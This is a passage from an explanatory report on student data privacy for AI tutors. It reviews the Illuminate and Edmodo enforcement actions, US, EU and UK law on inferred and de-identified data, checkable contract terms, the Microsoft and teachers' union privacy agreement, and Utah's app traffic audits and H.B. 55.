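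To prevent breaches, the amended COPPA rule requires companies to appoint a security coordinator, assess risks every year, test their protections regularly and oversee their service providers, according to Loeb & Loeb. For an AI tutor, those providers would include the company that supplies its language model.

### What regulators required of Illuminate and Edmodo

The Illuminate Education breach of December 2021 led to two sets of penalties. On 6 November 2025 the attorneys general of California, Connecticut and New York announced settlements worth $5.1 million. Connecticut's settlement was the first under its student-privacy law and, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement of Student Data Privacy Laws*, California's was the first under KOPIPA.

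California's investigators found that Illuminate had not deactivated the login of someone who had left years earlier, did not monitor for suspicious logins, and did not secure its backups separately from its live databases. After the organisers of an industry privacy pledge dropped Illuminate, the company still advertised in its privacy policy that it had signed the pledge.

The payments were small per student. According to figures in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025), New York received $1.7 million for 1.7 million students and California $3.25 million for 3 million, or about a dollar each. Connecticut received $150,000 for 28,610 students, or about $5.24 each. A vendor that weighed only the payment against the cost of better security might well choose the payment, so the changes required of vendors probably matter more.

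The FTC's case against Illuminate ended in June 2026 with an order but, judging by the published terms, no fine. The FTC alleged that a supplier had warned Illuminate about security weaknesses almost two years before the breach. According to the FTC's announcement of the proposed order, Illuminate then waited nearly two years to tell some districts, which had more than 380,000 students between them, about the breach.

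An older FTC case went further on data use. In May 2023, the FTC alleged that the classroom platform Edmodo had used children's data for advertising while relying on schools to handle consent, and that until 2020 it had kept the data indefinitely. Edmodo had already closed its American service.

| | Illuminate, three states (2025) | Illuminate, FTC (2026) | Edmodo, FTC (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $5.1 million | None | $6 million, suspended because Edmodo couldn't pay |
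| Collection | Minimise data | Collect only what the service reasonably needs | Don't make students supply more than an activity needs |
| Retention | Limit retention to the purpose and remind districts to review stored data | Delete unneeded data and publish a schedule with deadlines | Set and follow a retention schedule |
| Security | Close old logins, monitor access, protect backups, test for weaknesses | Run a full security programme | Not the main issue |
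| Use of data | Bring Connecticut school contracts into line with state law | Don't mislead anyone about privacy or breach notices | No advertising based on school consent |
| Models | Not among the published terms | Not among the published terms | Delete models built on data collected without proper consent |

Public comments improved the federal Illuminate order. The order proposed in late 2025 focused on deleting data the company no longer needed. The final order also bars the company from collecting or processing such data, a change EPIC had campaigned for. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* fairly criticised the proposed order as little more than a list of things any mature company should already do, but the proposal ran for ten years and, according to PolicyRisk, included an outside security assessment every two years. Few schools could get either commitment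 from a vendor on their own.

The Edmodo order is the more useful precedent for AI tutors because it treated a model as something a company can obtain unlawfully and must then delete. But the order applies only to Edmodo, and the remedy depended on missing consent. A vendor that trained its models with valid school consent and later suffered a breach wouldn't have to delete them on that ground.

FERPA played no direct part in these cases. Under FERPA, the Department of Education can withhold a school's funding, which punishes the students too, or bar a company from a school's records for at least five years. Parents have no right to sue under the law, which is one reason the lawsuits over PowerSchool and Naviance are based on other laws.

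### Scores, "anonymous" data and tutors at home

American law is unclear about inferred scores. Ana's mastery estimate probably counts as part of her education record under FERPA if the vendor keeps it for the school under her account. Her parents could then ask to see it, but they would have more trouble changing it, because the right to correct a record covers factual errors and not a teacher's judgement of a student's work. Nobody has settled whether a model's estimate is more like a factual entry or a teacher's judgement. It is even less clear how a school would show parents the 32 unlabelled numbers in a student embedding.

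COPPA covers data that a company collects from a child. The FTC declined to add inferences to its definition of personal information, but said they can fall under the existing definition when a company combines them with other personal data. So an estimate stored with Ana's account details would probably count as personal information.

The GDPR treats an AI system's inferences about a student as personal data. In a 2017 case brought by Peter Nowak, the Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. There is no obvious reason to treat a computer's assessment differently. Brazil's LGPD gives people the right to request a review of automated decisions that define their profile.

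Almost everywhere, the law regulates de-identified data less strictly, although the tests for de-identification differ. Under FERPA's main test, data are identifiable if a reasonable person in the school community could identify the student without personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances. The test therefore leaves out what a classmate knows from remembering which evenings Ana did her homework. The Kyoto logs might pass it, even though a few known minutes were enough to single out most of the secondary school students, and a classmate could know those minutes.

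Under European law, whether data is personal depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's bank resolution board, the Court of Justice confirmed that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. This makes a threat model legally useful. A file may no longer be personal data for a research team with no link to the school, while it would still be personal data for the vendor.

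Protection changes again when Ana uses a tutor that her school didn't choose. FERPA doesn't apply, because no school supplied the records. KOPIPA covers services designed and marketed for schools, so it normally doesn't cover a general chatbot. COPPA applies only if the service is directed at children under 13 or the company actually knows that a user is that young. A 14-year-old American who asks a general chatbot for algebra help at home may have less legal protection than in a similar conversation in class.

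In Britain, however, tutors that companies offer directly to families can face stricter rules than those provided by schools. The ICO's children's code applies to the first kind, but not to a tutor that a school provides if the vendor only follows the school's instructions. The UK GDPR still applies in that case. Under the EU's draft guidelines, tutors that students choose for themselves are not on the high-risk list unless they lead to a recognised qualification. The GDPR applies equally in both places, which makes it much simpler for families to understand.

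### Which protections the law encourages

The laws require some of the protections in the earlier sections, make others worthwhile and don't mention the rest.

| Protection | Position in law |
|---|---|
| Collect fewer fields | Required by the GDPR, the UK GDPR and the LGPD; partly by COPPA; left to the school by FERPA |
| Set expiry dates | Required by the GDPR and COPPA, but the organisation chooses the period |
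| Keep each district's data separate | Not required by name, but helps to meet general security duties |
| Run removal tests and test attacks | Not required by name, but useful evidence for an impact assessment |
| Use federated learning or a local tutor | Rewarded, because fewer companies receive the data; the student's records remain protected data |
| Add noise or release synthetic data | Rewarded if the result is truly anonymous; no law here sets a value for ε |
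| Remove a student's influence from a model | No clear standard; erasure rights may require it in Europe |
| Cap exposure for the worst-affected student | Largely ignored, though an impact assessment should consider that student |

Vendors have an incentive to call a dataset anonymous, because they then avoid most of the duties in this table for that dataset. The vendor also usually decides whether a dataset qualifies, so a school should have the data tested before accepting the label.

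## Write the contract and check that the vendor keeps it

Laws on student data set general duties, and a school has to turn them into contract terms that fit its tutor. A term is only useful if someone can tell when the vendor breaks it, so it should name a data field, a company, a deadline or a document.

### Terms a school can check

| Term | Vague wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Data fields | "Information needed to provide the service" | Account number, class, exercises, answers and chat text, and nothing else |
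| Purposes | "To provide and improve our services" | To choose exercises, reply to students and report to their teacher |
| Model training | "We develop AI responsibly" | No training, tuning or testing of any model on student data, with or without names, except the mastery model named here |
| Subcontractors | "Trusted partners" | Only the listed companies, with the fields each receives; 30 days' notice of a new one, and a right to leave without a fee |
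| Memory | "Students can manage their preferences" | Off until the school turns it on; students can read and delete every entry, and the tutor works without it |
| Retention | "As long as necessary" | Chat text for 28 days, backups for 90 more |
| Deletion proof | "We delete data on request" | Within 30 days, a dated list of every store, subcontractor and model covered, with the result of a search for the account number |
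| Breach notice | "Promptly" | Within 72 hours of first suspecting a breach, for as long as anyone holds the data |
| Audit | "We carry out regular security reviews" | Once a year and after any breach, an auditor chosen by the school may inspect servers, logs and subcontractor accounts |

If a company keeps Ana's messages for six years under the vague retention term, the school can only argue about what is "necessary". Under the other wording, the school can prove a violation by finding one message in the live system on day 29.

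The training ban exempts the mastery model because that model learns its rates from students' past answers. The exception names the model, so the vendor may not use the same answers to train a general chatbot. The contract should also name the exact edition of the product, bind any company that later buys the vendor, and let the school stop the flow of data as soon as it suspects a violation.

### What Microsoft agreed with the teachers' union

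On 7 September 2026 Microsoft signed a student privacy agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Microsoft was the first big AI developer to accept binding standards of this kind. The academy grew out of a $23 million partnership between the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and three AI companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it polices companies that are also its partners.

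The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools Memorandum of Agreement* (2026) bars Microsoft from training AI models on student or teacher data, even with names removed. It makes an exception for safety and security tools, such as those that detect self-harm or intruders. On request, a senior officer must sign a yearly statement that the company has complied with these terms.

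Students must be able to see and erase what a tool remembers about them, and to use the tool with memory off. Microsoft must publish its list of subcontractors, and a district that objects to a new one can leave without a penalty. Microsoft must report even a suspected breach within 72 hours. It may not offer students companion chatbots designed to create emotional attachment.

Some of the wording is looser than the summaries suggest:

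- The agreement covers only AI products designed and marketed mainly for education. General office, search and workplace-assistant products fall outside it, even when a school licenses them.
- Microsoft may use de-identified technical data about how people use the tools to improve its products, though not to train generative models or profile students. Sparks points out that people can sometimes be re-identified from such data.
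- Microsoft has up to 180 days to delete data from active systems, and backups can last up to 180 days. If the backup period starts when the other ends, a deleted message could survive for almost a year. Districts can set their own retention periods, but these limits apply once they ask for deletion.
- One clause keeps the duty to report breaches alive for as long as Microsoft or a subcontractor holds the data. Another ends it after two years at most. A district should write the longer duty into its own contract.
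- AFT announced that students "can never be tracked", but a district can approve tracking in writing. The same goes for long-term profiling, so a district that wants an adaptive tutor should specify exactly which profile it is approving.

Under the signed agreement, a district gets the protections only by adding them to its own contract. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, also describes them as terms that districts "can add" without having to renegotiate. But Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, reports Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the protections would apply to every district from 1 November, whether or not it did anything. A district should assume that it isn't covered until it has the terms in writing.

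Once it has them, it can end the contract over a serious violation that Microsoft fails to fix, and it can seek damages. The academy can remove Microsoft from the scheme and publicly announce the removal, but not while Microsoft is working diligently on a repair. The academy, the union or a district can also ask a court for an immediate order to stop ongoing harm. The agreement runs for two years, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice, but the ban on training with data Microsoft has already collected doesn't expire.

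On 9 November, AFT (2026) announced a similar binding agreement with Anthropic. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that by 2 December about two dozen districts, a tiny share of those in America, had expressed interest in adding the terms to their Microsoft contracts.

Defenders say the agreement substitutes for missing laws. Randi Weingarten, AFT's president, said that nobody else, including the federal government, had done the work. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the union's New York affiliate, said it gives districts leverage they lacked, though he supports the city's one-year ban on most student use of AI.

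Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, welcomed the limits on data collection and training in its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), but objected that schools would have to enforce the contract themselves and aren't equipped to. It wants laws that attorneys general and families can enforce, and a five-year pause on generative AI in schools. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns against AI in classrooms, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they don't deal with AI's effects on learning and well-being.

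A privacy contract can't settle whether children should use AI tutors at all. Fairplay's point about enforcement is a more direct criticism of the agreement, and evidence from Utah supports it.

### The Utah investigation

The Australian audit compared apps with their privacy policies, whereas Keith, Giboney and colleagues (2025), in *Utah EdTech App Data Collection and Sharing*, compared apps with signed contracts. Their team, from Brigham Young University and the nonprofit Internet Safety Labs, worked with Utah's State Board of Education from 2023 to 2025.

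Researchers identified about 3,000 apps in Utah schools and collected 3,162 agreement documents. The standard agreement includes a checklist where the vendor marks the data it will collect. On average, vendors had marked only three fields.

The researchers chose 100 apps, favouring widely used ones and mixing different types of agreement. For each test they followed roughly the same steps:

1. Create a profile of a student under 13, or use a test account from a school.
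2. Use every available function for 15 to 20 minutes while recording all the traffic.
3. Work out which company owns each address that receives data, and which fields each message contains.
4. Compare those fields with the checklist.

Suppose the agreement for Ana's tutor allows the vendor to collect her account number, class and answers, and the test finds that it collected her account number, answers and tablet identifier. It's fine that the vendor didn't collect her class, but it had no permission to collect the tablet identifier.

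Of the 85 apps with a standard agreement, 44 (52%) collected at least one data field that the agreement did not cover, and 11 (13%) shared such a field with a third party. Across all apps in the study, 61% shared some data with third parties. 36% sent data to advertising companies, including one app that sent data to 54 such companies.

The 52% includes both trivial and serious cases. Many of the unlisted fields were usernames, passwords and internet addresses, which a login normally needs. One vendor had declared that it collected no data at all, although students had to log in. But another app, when used through a teacher account, collected 13 unlisted fields about students, including birth date, ethnicity and family income status, and sent them all to an outside company.

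Advertising companies most often received a unique identifier, and the checklist had no box for it. Some vendors had marked a box for internet addresses and cookies, which arguably covers the identifier, while others had marked nothing relevant.

The researchers gave vendors the results and followed up for another ten months. They let vendors that responded adequately stay anonymous in the published report, which encouraged cooperation but prevents parents from looking up those apps.

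| Reply about fields outside the agreement | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Signed a new agreement, or promised to | 31 |
| Explained the difference adequately | 13 |
| Did not reply | 5 |
| Gave an inadequate reply | 1 |

The 13 explanations mostly concerned commercial accounts that the testers had used instead of school accounts, and the researchers removed those differences from the results. The 31 new agreements need a closer look, because a vendor that just adds the extra fields to the checklist complies with the contract but collects as much about Ana as before. Before signing, a school should ask why the tutor needs each new field.

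Of the 28 vendors asked about advertising traffic, seven had already changed their sites or did so after the letter, typically by altering analytics or video settings or removing tracking code. The state's reviewer thought these problems were unintentional.

Twenty of 36 vendors said that the student or education versions of their apps had no targeted advertising or no advertising at all. Keith and colleagues couldn't check which versions schools used, so their results show what could happen to student data, not how often it did. The apps weren't a random sample, and the agreements dated from summer 2023 or earlier.

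Fagen Friedman & Fulfrost's *New Utah Study Shows Widespread Sharing by Vendors of Student Data* (2025) concludes, on thin evidence, that misuse was more common in free versions than in paid ones. Seven vendors said their data practices differed between the two, but the study didn't measure rates of misuse by price. The law firm is probably right that the problems extend beyond Utah, since most of these vendors sell nationwide.

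### What a traffic test misses

A traffic test shows only what leaves the student's device. The tester can see Ana's question go to the vendor's server, but not what that server then sends to the model provider. A tutor could therefore pass the test and still send every message to a company that the contract doesn't mention.

The timing of a traffic test can affect its result too. Keith and colleagues tested one app twice, several months apart. It sent data to nine third parties in the first test, eight of them in advertising, and to none in the second. The vendor may have stopped sharing, or the app may not have been due to send anything during the second test. A traffic test also can't show how long a recipient keeps the data or what it does with them.

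To check what happens between servers, a school needs evidence from the vendor's side:

- **Complete prompts.** The vendor supplies the exact text its server sent to the model provider for an invented student, including everything the tutor added to the student's messages.
- **Outgoing connections.** An auditor checks the server's log for the same period. If the invented student sent 40 messages and the log shows 52 requests to model providers, the vendor has to explain the other 12. They might be memory summaries, or they might have gone to a second provider.
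- **Provider records.** Usage reports or invoices from the model provider should match the vendor's log.
- **Provider terms and settings.** The vendor's contract and account settings should show whether the provider stores prompts or trains on them.

A vendor can prepare a clean demonstration, so this evidence is much stronger if the auditor chooses the time and reads the logs directly. Even then, the logs don't show what the model provider does with a prompt after receiving it. For that, the school has to rely on the provider's contract and on independent audits of the provider.

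The Microsoft agreement requires several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type II, an independent auditor's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The school should check that the report covers the tutor and its connection to the model provider, because a report on the company's payroll system would not show whether Ana's messages are protected.

### Utah's law on reports and audits

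The Utah Legislature's *Privacy Compliance for Education Technology Vendors* (H.B. 55, 2026), which takes effect on 1 July 2026, addresses some of these problems. It lets anyone report a suspected violation to the state board's student data privacy team. If the team finds the report credible, relevant and specific enough, it must begin an audit or investigation of the vendor.

Contracts must also let the school, or someone it appoints, audit the vendor. When a school discovers that a vendor has used student data unlawfully, it has 30 days to notify the vendor. If the vendor doesn't then fix the problem as far as practicable and take steps to prevent a repeat, the school must end the contract, but no sooner than 30 days after the notice. The vendor can't charge a fee for this termination.

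A school that discovers a violation on 1 October could therefore send its notice on 31 October and end the contract on 30 November. The tutor could keep collecting data for those 60 days, so the contract needs a right to suspend data sharing. The school also decides whether the repair is good enough, and a school that depends heavily on the tutor may be tempted to accept a weak repair.

Utah's H.B. 55 doesn't apply to general-audience apps, so a general chatbot could fall outside both that law and the Microsoft agreement, even if a teacher uses it in class.

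Another weakness of the law is that it requires audits only after a report. Before passing the bill, the Utah Legislature removed a clause that would have required the state board to carry out other compliance audits as well. A parent may notice an advertisement in a maths app, but is very unlikely to notice one server sending Ana's messages to another, so reports will tend to cover the violations that are easiest to see. The bill also provides no money for the audits.

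### What small districts can share

A district with one technology manager can't negotiate with every vendor or inspect their servers. Utah's standard agreement reduces this work by letting districts sign up to terms that another district has already negotiated. Of the 3,162 documents that Keith and colleagues collected, 911 were original agreements and 2,251 were sign-ups.

Any mistake in a shared agreement, such as a blank checklist that the original district accepted, passes to every district that signs up. The arrangement can also fail when the vendor is sold. After buying the video app Loom, Atlassian told the state that it had no record of the district that signed Loom's original agreement, although that district had been a customer. Atlassian also had a policy against signing customers' own agreements.

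State audits give districts technical skill and bargaining power that few have alone, but the audits are slow. At Utah's rate of 100 apps in about two years, testing 3,000 would take about 60 years. A state should start with the apps that hold the most sensitive data about the most students, and add a few at random so that no vendor can assume its apps won't be tested. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* suggests that states also write model contract clauses, review high-risk systems before schools use them and give districts technical help.

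Districts can share an audit without waiting for their state. H.B. 55 lets a school appoint someone else to carry out its audit, so 40 districts with the same tutor could appoint the same auditor and split the bill. If the audit cost $40,000, each would pay $1,000. Each district would still have to check its own setup, because the auditor won't know whether its teachers use the school edition or have signed students up for the free one.
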